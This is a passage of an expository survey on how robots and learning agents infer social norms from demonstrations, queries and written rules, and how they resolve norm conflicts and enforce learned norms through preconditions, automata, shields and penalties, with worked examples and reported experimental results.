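A person who knows part of a norm can write that part down and let a program learn the rest from demonstrations. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, tries this on cars at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. Under the true norm, which the program doesn't know, a car may always wait at the stop line but must not stop on the crossing. It may enter the crossing only if the light is green, no pedestrian is closer than 3 metres and no emergency vehicle is present.

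The demonstrators were 300 simulated drivers who obeyed this norm. Pedestrians crossed only when the cars had a red light, and drivers never hesitated at green. About 81 of the 216 situations therefore never came up, including every one with a green light and a pedestrian within 3 metres.

In each situation a car can stay where it is or advance one position, and a neural network gives both moves a permission value between 0 and 1. Something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move, and permitted if it is true after at least one. The network learns from three sources:

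- The demonstrations raise the value of each move that a driver made and lower the value of the alternative in the same situation.
- A written rule states that a car must never be on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian.
- An axiom of deontic logic states that some move is always permitted. It guarantees that whatever is obligatory is also permitted (O p → P p).

The rule and the axiom apply to all 216 situations, including those the drivers never encountered.

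Sulc tested the network on 2,000 new simulated drivers, half of whom broke the norm. This time, pedestrians also came close when the light was green. The table compares the network with three simpler methods. The first permits only the moves in the recordings, which is the default Scheutz and Little use. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Violations flagged, pedestrian on the crossing | Violations flagged, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful but unseen waits flagged | Law-abiding drivers flagged |
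|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid every unseen move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Demonstrations, with the written rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Demonstrations, written rule and axiom | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The strict default flagged every violation in the first two columns, but it also flagged 79% of the law-abiding drivers. The network trained only on demonstrations made the more dangerous error of never flagging a car that entered the crossing while a pedestrian was on it, because it had learned that cars go when the light is green.

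Adding the written rule as a filter corrected this but left the car with no permitted move, because entering was now forbidden and the recordings contained no example of waiting at green. Since the axiom requires some move to be permitted, waiting had to be permitted.

The network can also satisfy the axiom in the wrong way. When Sulc only added the axiom to the training objective, the network permitted the forbidden move again in three of five runs. The final version therefore blocks moves that break the written rule before applying the axiom.

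The written rule covers only pedestrians on the crossing. The network extended it a little to pedestrians standing nearby, but missed 71% of those violations, a figure that varied widely between runs. It also never learned that a driver may wait at a green light when pedestrians are farther away, because no driver did so and neither the rule nor the axiom implies it. Sulc presents the case as an illustration and notes that near the recorded data, a simple list of the demonstrated moves does as well as any of the models.

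### Ask about the cases that matter

The most direct way to find out whether an unseen action is forbidden is to ask. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that chooses its questions by comparing rival formulas. It keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the answers so far, and takes one of the shortest as its first guess. It then picks a rival from the list and searches for a sequence of events that one formula accepts and the other rejects. The user says whether that sequence is acceptable, and the answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other formula inconsistent with it.

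In one example, the user of a delivery robot wants every pickup to lead to a later delivery, with no second pickup in between. At some point the two formulas are:

- Guess: G(pickup → F X deliver), every pickup must have a later delivery.
- Rival: G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), every pickup must have a later delivery and no other pickup before it.

The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the guess but not the rival. The user rejects it, so the rival becomes the new guess.

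To find such sequences, the program first tries a stock of short ones. If none of them works, it extends sequences one event at a time until one formula accepts the sequence and the other does not. After each event, it rewrites both formulas to state what remains to be satisfied. If no sequence distinguishes the two formulas, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking the user.

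Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules with a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. The program started with ten random sequences labelled by the teacher, so it needed no demonstrations. For 20 of the rules, any sequence of events was possible, and the program needed an average of 6.2 further questions. The other 16 rules applied to simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi service, where only some sequences can happen. For these, it needed an average of 2.5. The program found a correct rule every time if it compared its guess with every rival rule, of which there could be millions.

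When the program compared only three rival rules at a time, it often stopped too early. In the simulated worlds it returned 135 wrong rules in 320 runs, and up to 60 random test sequences per rule showed only three of them to be wrong. The wrong rules differed from the right ones in cases that random behaviour almost never reaches. Recording more behaviour would be a slow way to find such cases, even if the recordings included violations.

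The teacher can also answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Does anything happen that should not happen?" and "Is something required missing?" This helps with learning norms because a user who rejects a sequence may be objecting to a violation or may only mean that the job isn't finished. When the program used correct hints to narrow its search, it needed up to 16% fewer questions. When it used incorrect hints this way, it found the right rule in only 43 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds. If it used hints only to decide which rivals to consider first, even incorrect ones did no harm as long as it eventually compared all of them. Roy and Huang have not yet tested the method with people.

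An earlier experiment did involve people. Shah and Shah proposed that a robot should start from a few demonstrations and then perform the task in a way that it is unsure is acceptable. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives an example with two candidate rules for setting a dinner table. Both forbid the fork and require the bowl. One of them, which has a probability of 0.3, also requires the plate to go down before the bowl. A cautious robot would put down the plate and then the bowl, but it would learn nothing because this satisfies both rules. The robot instead puts down only the bowl and asks whether that was acceptable, because the probability that it is acceptable is 0.7, the closest to 0.5 of the available options.

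In simulations with software teachers, learners that received only demonstrations became about as confident as those that asked questions, but their rules were less accurate. Shah and colleagues suspect that several identical demonstrations made the learner too confident in an overly strict rule.

The researchers then had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 by remote control. Each gave two demonstrations and judged three attempts by the robot. For 21 participants, all five objects had to go on the table. For the other six, the dinner plate and bowl were required, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden. The robot then set the table three times for each participant and never made a mistake.

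However, the most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 participants in the first task, but for only two of the six in the second. The robot could perform the second task perfectly without knowing which objects were optional, for instance by leaving out the knife and fork every time. So flawless performance is poor evidence that a robot has learned the difference between "you need not" and "you must not".

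Trying an action to learn whether it is allowed is also acceptable only when a mistake is harmless. A robot can put a bowl in the wrong place to see what its owner thinks, but it should not touch a patient without consent to find out whether it may. When a mistake could do harm, the robot could instead ask by describing the situation, as Roy and Huang's method permits.

### Needless restrictions and missed prohibitions

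The approaches differ in the mistakes they tend to make and in how much they ask of people.

| Approach | Main risk | What people have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid whatever nobody did | Needless restrictions, especially with few or similar demonstrators | Varied demonstrations without violations |
| Choose the strictest formula | Habits become rules, and some prohibitions are still missed | Varied demonstrations, propositions and a size limit |
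| Add a written rule and an axiom | Missed prohibitions just outside the written rule | Demonstrations, and someone who can state part of the norm correctly |
| Ask | A wrong answer can eliminate the right rule | Propositions, and a reliable judgement on every question |

The asymmetry behind Gold's result is an argument for starting with strict rules. If a robot's rules wrongly forbid carers to wait outside a door, one recording of a carer waiting there will correct them, but if the rules wrongly permit the robot to walk in, no recording of good behaviour will. That correction has to come from a person who objects or who answers a question from the program. A designer could also set the default separately for each kind of action, so that touching a person is forbidden until somebody shows or says otherwise, while moving a chair is permitted until somebody complains.

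A strict norm can be dangerous in situations that recordings are unlikely to include. For example, if no recorded carer ever had to enter without knocking because a patient had fallen, a robot with the strictest norm would knock and stay outside when a patient fell. One question about a fallen patient would correct this, but the program can ask it only if someone has given it a proposition for a fall.

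## What if learned norms conflict, have exceptions or differ between demonstrators?

When a patient falls behind a closed door, a carer cannot obey both a norm to help at once and a norm to knock and wait. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a situation in which an agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms, whatever it does. A planner that maximizes this probability cannot rank its options in a conflict, because every course of action scores zero, even one that breaks every norm.

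In standard logics of obligation, if an agent has two obligations that it cannot meet together, one can derive that everything is obligatory. Logicians call this normative explosion. Preventing it means weakening some principle that otherwise seems obvious, such as "ought implies can". Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid the problem by computing which norms the robot should suspend, and for how long, instead of deriving its obligations.

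### Suspending a norm at a price

In this method, each norm is an LTL formula φ with a positive weight w for its importance. The total cost of a trajectory τ is the weighted sum of its violation costs, each of which counts the time steps that one would have to ignore for that norm to hold:

Viol(τ) = w₁Viol(τ, φ₁) + … + wₙViol(τ, φₙ)

At every step, the robot picks an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm works like ignoring a step in norm inference, except that the penalty is w instead of 1. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty, discounting later penalties.

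Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They chose the norms and weights themselves, so the test involved no demonstrations.

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor, and the person has a one in eight chance of changing rooms at each step. The expected penalty for leaving the glass for a single step is 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up even though this damages it.

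In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person may be on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting the call is about 4, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 100. The total of 104 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

This last decision depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the total penalty for a permanently dirty room is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a factor of 0.995, it would be 200, and vacuuming would then carry a smaller total penalty than warning the person and leaving the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

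### Learning the weights from behaviour

Few people could say whether injuring someone is 200 times as bad as damaging a robot, or 2,000 times. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, therefore infer the weights from demonstrations. The researchers supply a list of possible norms, and the program looks for weights that would make a norm-following agent behave like the demonstrator. The weights add up to 1, because only their ratios affect behaviour. The program works as follows:

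1. As in norm inference, it pairs each recorded state of the world with an automaton's internal state, but now with one automaton for each norm.
2. It takes as its "observed policy" the hypothetical agent from norm inference's action-based score, which picks at random from the actions the demonstrator took in each combined state.
3. It computes how much each action would eventually violate each norm if the agent behaved optimally under the current weights. From these costs it builds a softened version of the optimal policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × weighted cost). A truly optimal agent would only ever take the cheapest actions. Softening gives every action some probability, and makes the probabilities change smoothly with the weights. As in Scobee and Sastry's model, a larger β means behaviour closer to optimal.
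4. It measures how far the softened policy is from the observed one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, Σ p ln(p/q). Here p is the probability of an action under the observed policy, q is its probability under the softened one, and the sum is over actions. The program adds up these values over the states the observed policy would pass through, with discounting.
5. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this total, adjusts them so that none is negative and they still add up to 1, and starts again from step 3.

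To compute the gradient in step 5, the program compares each norm's violation cost for the observed actions with the cost that the softened policy predicts. If the demonstrator breaks a norm less than predicted, that norm's weight tends to go up. The calculation is approximate because it ignores how changing the weights changes the future behaviour on which the costs depend.

Suppose a patient cries out behind a closed door. A carer who walks in without knocking breaks the knocking norm for one step, while a carer who knocks and waits leaves the cry unanswered for three steps. If both norms have a weight of 0.5 and β is 1, the weighted violations are 0.5 and 1.5, and the softened policy walks in with probability 0.73. In the recordings, carers always walk in, so they break the knocking norm for more steps than predicted (1 rather than 0.73) and leave the cry unanswered for fewer (0 rather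 than 0.81). With a step size of 0.1, the weight for answering the cry rises to 0.55 and the weight for knocking falls to 0.45, which raises the probability of walking in to 0.77.

Further steps would push the weight for knocking towards zero, even if knocking matters a good deal to the carers. Their behaviour only shows that one step of intrusion matters less to them than three steps of neglect, so the weight for knocking could be anything up to three times the weight for avoiding neglect.

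Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the program on a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and should spend as much time as possible in a "good" cell in the top-left corner. A "bad" cell, which it should avoid, is directly between the two corners. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a wrong direction. The demonstrator was the researchers' own planner, which produced ten recordings of ten steps for each set of weights. Its behaviour depends on the ratio of the weight for avoiding the bad cell to the weight for being in the good one.

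| Ratio | Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (good, bad) | Learned weights (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes around it through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes around it along the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Above 14 | Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

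The learned weights were in the right range each time but did not match the true ones, as expected, because all ratios in a range lead to the same behaviour. In the first three cases, an agent with the learned weights behaved exactly like the demonstrator.

In the fourth case, the agent acted wrongly in some cells. The program had also received two false norms as distractions, and it gave a weight of 0.066 to one of them, "never be in the good cell", which is the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low. The demonstrations also make this mistake easy, because an agent that stays away from the good cell to avoid slipping into the bad one behaves much like an agent that is trying to avoid the good cell itself.

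The running time of both the planner and the learning program grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm adds an automaton to the model and doubles the number of ways to keep or suspend norms, so 20 norms give more than a million combinations at every step. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this makes the method impractical for real systems. Kasenberg also leaves joint learning of the norms and their weights to future work.

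Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a program could invent dilemmas and ask people about them. This would work well because the range of possible weights narrows most when the demonstrator is close to choosing differently.

### Penalties instead of bans

The constraint inference methods described earlier mostly treat whatever the demonstrator avoids as forbidden. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) infers soft constraints, which an agent may break for a penalty. As before, the program is given the task reward. It assumes that the demonstrator maximizes this reward minus unknown penalties, and estimates a penalty for each cell, action and cell colour. If its current model predicts that demonstrators will enter green cells more often than they do, it raises the penalty for green. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, the method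 also allows for actions that sometimes fail.

The program can convert each penalty into a probability that a constraint exists, 1/(1 + e^(−(penalty − σ)/σ)), where σ measures how much rewards vary. A penalty of zero becomes a probability of 0.27, and a penalty of 3σ becomes 0.88. The formula makes it convenient to compare penalties across environments, but the probabilities should not be taken literally, because even a penalty of zero gives 27%.

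Glazier and colleagues tested their program on 9-by-9 grids with software demonstrators. It did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's on hard constraints. With soft constraints, it rarely inferred a constraint that didn't exist, if small overestimates weren't counted as errors. When the researchers moved the start, goal, coloured cells and constrained cells, a program that already had the penalties learned on the old grid earned more reward and learned faster than one that started from scratch.

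However, the experiments barely test whether the program can tell a minor norm from a serious one, because every constraint had a true penalty of 50. A straight move had a penalty of 4, so breaking a constraint was as bad as taking more than 12 extra steps. Detours that long are probably rare on such a small grid, so the demonstrators would have treated most of these soft constraints as bans.

### Choosing between the task and the norm

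Another approach is to learn one policy for the task and another for the norms, then choose between them at each step. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tests this in Pac-Man. The player earns points by eating dots and loses by running into a ghost. After eating a special capsule, the player can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each, but the researchers set a norm against eating them.

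The researchers would have preferred human demonstrators but used software, which they trained with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost eaten. To imitate human error, the software made a random move 3% of the time. From 100 of its games, IRL inferred a reward function with a large penalty for eating ghosts, and reinforcement learning turned this into a norm-following policy. A second policy learned to maximize the ordinary score. An "orchestrator" then learned which policy to use in each situation. Its reward was λ times the inferred reward plus (1 − λ) times the game's reward, including estimates of later rewards, with λ set by the user.

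On its own, the norm-following policy ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,269 points, where the maximum without eating ghosts is 1,370. The score-maximizing policy averaged 1,676 points. With moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the score-maximizing policy while no ghost could be eaten and to switch to the norm-following policy when one could. A person can see which policy is in control at any moment, although the policies themselves may not be readable.

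The orchestrator ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. A user therefore could not improve compliance gradually by raising λ a little at a time. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work could learn λ from demonstrations.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, used a psychological model of choice as the orchestrator. In multi-alternative decision field theory, a person's attention jumps at random between considerations, and preferences build up until the person decides. In their example, a student chooses lunch by taste and health:

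| Dish | Taste | Health | Change when thinking of taste | Change when thinking of health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 | −2.5 | +3 |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 | +3.5 | −3 |
| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Each change is the dish's rating minus the average rating of the other two. Old preferences fade slightly at each step, and the preference for one dish reduces the preference for similar dishes. For the robot, the options are its actions, and the two considerations are the task and the constraints.

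This psychological model can reproduce the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option over two extremes. Suppose the task policy chooses three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the norm-following policy chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two policies gives the middle action a probability of 1/3 and leaves 2/3 for the other two, so at least one of them must have a probability of 1/3 or more. The psychological model can therefore make the middle action the single most likely choice in a case where a weighted average can't.

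In 100 random grid worlds, agents using the psychological model took shorter paths and violated fewer constraints than agents using a weighted average. They also behaved more like the demonstrators, especially when the constraints had a high weight. But the demonstrators were software agents following the best policy for their world, so the experiment does not show that the trade-offs were human-like. Glazier and colleagues planned to run experiments with people.

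### Exceptions

A penalty makes a norm breakable but doesn't specify when breaking it is right. A defeasible rule can specify this, because it holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule overrides it. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) point out that people often add exceptions or change their minds, so norms come to conflict over time. They developed a logic of obligations with defeasible rules and proved that it resolves such conflicts.

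*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns new rules from demonstrations and lets them override old ones. Like Baert's method, it alternates between marking actions as forbidden and using inductive logic programming to turn them into general rules. It learns the rules using ACUITY, an interactive rule-learning system. Baert's method removes forbidden actions altogether, but Symplex only subtracts a penalty from the reward, and newer rules carry larger penalties.

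Deane and Ray tested the program in a small traffic simulation. It learned that an action is invalid if it would take the car off the road, and that the car must not enter a junction when the light is red. The researchers then added demonstrations from a larger map with a pothole blocking the road. From these, the program learned that any action other than turning in a certain direction is invalid just before the pothole. Leaving the road still carried a penalty, but breaking the newer rule carried a larger one. The car therefore drove around the pothole and returned to the road, whereas a strict ban on leaving the road would have left it stuck.

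This is an illustration from a two-page extended abstract that doesn't report how often the method works, and the demonstrations were probably simulated. The learned "exception" is a separate rule that leaves the rule about staying on the road unchanged. The two rules contradict each other at the pothole, and a reader would need to see the penalties to know which one takes priority.

Giving priority to newer rules is risky as well. If the program encountered the pothole first and ordinary roads later, the rule about staying on the road could get the larger penalty. A rule such as "stay on the road unless it is blocked" would avoid both problems. Deane and Ray suggest that a person could help ACUITY find such a rule by rejecting the first version or showing it a well-chosen example.

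### When demonstrators want different things

The methods so far treat all the recordings as the work of one demonstrator, or of several with the same aims. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate constraints that everyone shares from aims that differ between individuals. (This is a different Shah from the one who led the table-setting studies.) The recordings don't say who made them, so the program alternates between three tasks:

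- It estimates the probability that each recording came from each type of demonstrator.
- It adjusts a reward function for each type, relying most on the recordings that probably belong to that type.
- It adds shared constraints one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does, but judges each candidate by how well it helps to explain the recordings of all types together.

The tests used small grids with grass, rocks and water. One software demonstrator preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. The program used ten recordings of each to learn both preferences and mark the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither demonstrator had a reason to go there.

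On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type of demonstrator. Separating demonstrators into two types seems to explain little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran their program with only one type, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two, and this difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Learning the rewards instead of assuming them may explain more of the improvement, but the experiments don't test this.

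The user has to say in advance how many types of demonstrator there are. The program also learns only hard constraints, and a single recording of someone entering a cell is enough to rule out a ban on it.

A more basic limitation is that the program can't represent a norm that only part of a community accepts. It treats any disagreement between demonstrators as a difference in what they like. If half the people in a park kept off the grass because they thought walking on it was wrong, the program would learn that those people dislike grass. A robot would need to recognize such a norm before it could choose whether to follow it only around the people who accept it or everywhere, out of caution.

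### Is a learned weight a norm?

Kasenberg notes that observed behaviour may be a compromise between inconsistent principles. A weight learned from such behaviour reflects the compromises people made, which are not always the ones they should have made. Glazier and colleagues begin both papers by asking whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. Recordings of real traffic would include a few drivers rushing to hospital and many who are just late. A single penalty fitted to all of them may predict speeding fairly well, but it will be too high for the emergencies and too low for everyone else.

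One argument for learned weights is that people also learn to handle conflicts by watching others, and that an experienced nurse's choices are good evidence of how to balance privacy against safety. This is reasonable if someone has picked the demonstrators for their judgement, since nobody can tell from the recordings whose judgement to trust.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more general objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. They argue that calling an agent's behaviour moral makes sense only relative to a separate moral standard, and that the Pac-Man agent has none. They discuss the 2019 version of the agent, from *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). The reward function inferred from the demonstrations combines the penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for eating dots and winning. An outside observer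 can still judge the agent by counting the ghosts it eats, but the objection shows why the agent itself could not explain which part of its reward is the norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights are better in this respect because each belongs to a separate formula.

Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that moral reasons are just numbers to add up. Suppose you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. You should save the child, but the promise still counts, so you might feel that you owe your friend an apology. A single total loses this information. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner retains some of it because it records which norms the robot has suspended, and a robot could use this record to decide when to apologize.

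Like Baum and colleagues, Knoks and Slavkovik object that a fixed ranking of norms ignores the situation. The objection also applies to fixed weights, because they let a minor norm outweigh a major one only if the robot would break the minor one for longer or with a higher probability.

Some people object to this kind of trade-off. In the vacuum robot's norms, a room that stays dirty forever carries a penalty of 100 and an injury lasting one step carries a penalty of 40,000, so the robot would accept up to a 1 in 400 risk of injury to avoid a permanently dirty room. A higher weight on injury would reduce the acceptable risk, but with any finite weight the robot would still accept some risk for a clean floor. Baum and colleagues argue that some norms are meant to exclude certain gains as reasons altogether. On this view, a patient's refusal to be touched rules out a tidier bed as a reason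 for touching them.

Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe ranking norms by priority and using weights only between norms of equal rank, although their experiments used weights alone. A strict ranking also causes problems when outcomes depend on chance. Almost any movement near a person carries some risk of injury, so a robot that ranked avoiding injury above everything else would give up any task to make a tiny risk slightly smaller. The designer would have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which would again be a kind of trade-off between safety and completing the task.

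Demonstrations cannot show whether a norm can ever be outweighed. In the 3-by-3 grid, every ratio above 14 leads to the same behaviour, even if the weight for the good cell is zero. A carer who never touches a patient without consent in a thousand recordings may think that nothing could justify doing so, or may never have had a strong enough reason. If a community wants a norm never to be traded off against other goals, somebody has to tell the robot so.

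## How is a learned norm built into a symbolic controller?

Suppose a program has inferred the rule "do not leave before paying" from watching shoppers. The rule has no effect until someone connects it to the part of the robot that chooses actions. A programmer can do this by making payment a precondition of leaving. Alternatively, the planner can run an automaton alongside the plan to track whether the robot has paid. A run-time check, called a shield, can block or replace an action that would break the rule. The robot can also subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it leaves without paying.

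These options offer different guarantees even if the robot's sensors and its model of the world are perfect.

| Where the rule goes | What is guaranteed | If no compliant action exists | How to revise the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition of *leave* | No plan includes an unpaid exit | The planner finds no plan | Edit *leave* and every other action that takes the robot outside |
| Automaton alongside the plan | No plan reaches the state "left without paying" | The planner finds no plan, unless it may ignore steps at a cost | Change the formula and build a new automaton |
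| Shield | The robot never carries out an action that the shield rejects | The designer has to provide a fallback, such as stopping | Change the formula and leave the controller as it is |
| Penalty | The robot breaks the rule only if it gains more than the penalty | The robot takes the option with the best total | Change the formula or the number, then plan or train again |

### Preconditions and Golog programs

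For the shop, a suitable precondition of *leave* is that the robot has paid for everything it is carrying. This precondition lets a robot with an empty basket leave, which the formula ¬leave U paid does not. The planner needs no extra memory because "paid" stays true after the payment. A rule such as "stop offering help after three refusals" is harder to build in because the programmer has to add a count of refusals to the facts.

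If the till is closed, the planner can still find a plan for leaving the shop, as long as putting the goods back is an available action. Otherwise it returns no plan and the robot stays in the shop. That is usually acceptable, but not in a fire, so the precondition needs an exception for the fire alarm.

In a Golog program, a programmer can also write the rule as a test, a condition that must be true before the program continues. But some duties begin only when the robot does something. Picking up a loaf, for example, creates a duty to pay for it or put it back. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, the logic on which Golog is based. It also extends regression, which works back through a series of actions one at a time to turn a question about what will be true afterwards into a question about the starting situation. A robot could use this to work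 out in advance which duties a plan would leave it with. The paper does not cover how to learn obligations.

Preconditions restrict only the robot's own actions, but the people around it act too. A customer may drop something into the robot's basket after it has paid, or the cashier may close the till. In *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, Hofmann and Claßen (2024) divide the actions in a Golog program into the robot's and the environment's. Any number of environment actions can happen before the robot's next turn. Their method takes a program and a temporal formula, and looks for a policy that completes the program and satisfies the formula whatever the environment does.

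The method splits the formula into a part to check now and a part to check later. For example, ¬leave U paid holds if the robot has paid, or if it is not leaving now and the same formula holds from the next step. The method combines the part of the formula still to be checked with the part of the program still to be run and a finite description of the possible worlds. It treats the result as a game against the environment, in which the robot can choose among its own actions but cannot rule out any of the environment's.

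A policy found this way is guaranteed to work in every initial situation consistent with what the robot knows, provided the environment eventually stops acting. However, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a policy exists. Hofmann and Claßen therefore restrict the logic to formulas with two variables, exclude circular dependencies between the effects of actions, and require every action in the program to name specific objects. Under these restrictions, the method always finds a policy if one exists. If the till might close for good while the robot is holding goods that it cannot put back, the designer will find out before the robot enters the shop. The designer must supply the formula, which could be learned.

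### Automata and restraining bolts

A planner can also search over pairs of a world state and an automaton state, as norm inference does, and drop every branch that reaches "left without paying". This handles rules about history without changing any action. If the planner may instead ignore steps for a penalty, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's work on conflicts, it will always have an action available, but it can then break the norm by accepting the penalty.

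*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) attaches an automaton to a robot that learns by trial and error. The automaton is called a restraining bolt, after a Star Wars device that restricts what a droid can do. In one example, a simulated robot at a party gets a reward for each drink or snack it delivers. The bolt adds the rule that each person gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. The robot cannot tell people apart or remember whom it has served, but the bolt has its own sensors for identity, age and items received.

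After each step, the bolt updates its automaton and sends the robot the automaton's current state. It also gives an extra reward when the formula is satisfied. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy for the combined rewards using only its own observations and the automaton's state. In a shop, the bolt could be connected to the till, so the robot would not need any concept of payment.

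The bolt has less control than its name suggests, because it influences the robot only through rewards. The robot therefore conforms "as much as possible", and a large enough reward for speed could outweigh the rule. The designer has to know roughly how large the robot's ordinary rewards are before setting the bolt's reward. Changing the rule means retraining the robot.

The researchers wrote those rules by hand. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) learns the automaton from an expert instead. The expert can do the task and tell good attempts from bad ones, but cannot state the rule. An algorithm called L* builds an automaton that accepts the good attempts and rejects the bad ones, and this automaton becomes the restraining bolt for another agent.

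The expert and the learner can have very different abilities. De Giacomo and colleagues' poster describes a version of the game Breakout in which both agents had to clear columns of bricks from left to right. The expert could shoot the bricks, while the learner could only bounce a ball at them. In a game like Minecraft, the expert could jump straight to any tool, while the learner had to walk. The learner could still use the automaton, because the automaton responds only to results such as a column disappearing. This is useful for norms, since a robot rarely has the same body as the people it learns from.

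However, according to WhiteMech's web page for the experiments, *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the researchers chose a formula first and used it to label a software player's attempts as good or bad. The experiments therefore do not show a program discovering an unknown rule. Each game had a single good sequence of events and many bad ones, whereas people who follow a norm provide many good examples and hardly any bad ones. The learned automaton usually differed from the original but was "close enough".

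### Blocking an action or charging for it

A normative supervisor is a separate program that reasons about norms and advises or restricts the program that chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the same supervisor both as a shield and as a source of penalties, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods. Neufeld wrote the norms rather than having the supervisor learn them.

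The test was a small game of Pac-Man on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. The norms were that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. At each step, the supervisor translates the state of the game into facts and adds the norms as defeasible rules. A theorem prover then works out which actions are forbidden.

As a shield, the supervisor removes the forbidden actions. If no actions are left, it scores every action by how much of the normative system it would violate and allows only those with the lowest score. As a source of penalties, the supervisor subtracts a point during training whenever the player takes a forbidden action. The player learns to avoid penalties as a separate objective from scoring points. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as compliant.

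| How the supervisor was used | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Shield during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The shield stopped the player from eating ghosts but made it play worse, because the player had learned its strategy without the shield. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that takes a private road, finds it may not continue, and has to turn back. In the shop, a robot with only a shield might carry its goods to the exit and get stuck there. A robot trained with penalties would learn to go to the till first, but might occasionally still leave without paying. Combining penalties with a shield worked best, since the player learned from the penalties to take the norm into account when planning, and the shield prevented nearly all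 the remaining violations.

Revising the norms was easy. Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, which overrode the prohibition, and players trained with the new norms behaved exactly like the player without a supervisor.

The penalties are less suited to duties that arise when another duty is not met. Suppose a robot ought to pay at the till and, if it doesn't, ought to leave the money on the counter. Neufeld's method would give the same penalty for leaving the money as for just walking out, so the robot would have no reason to prefer leaving the money.

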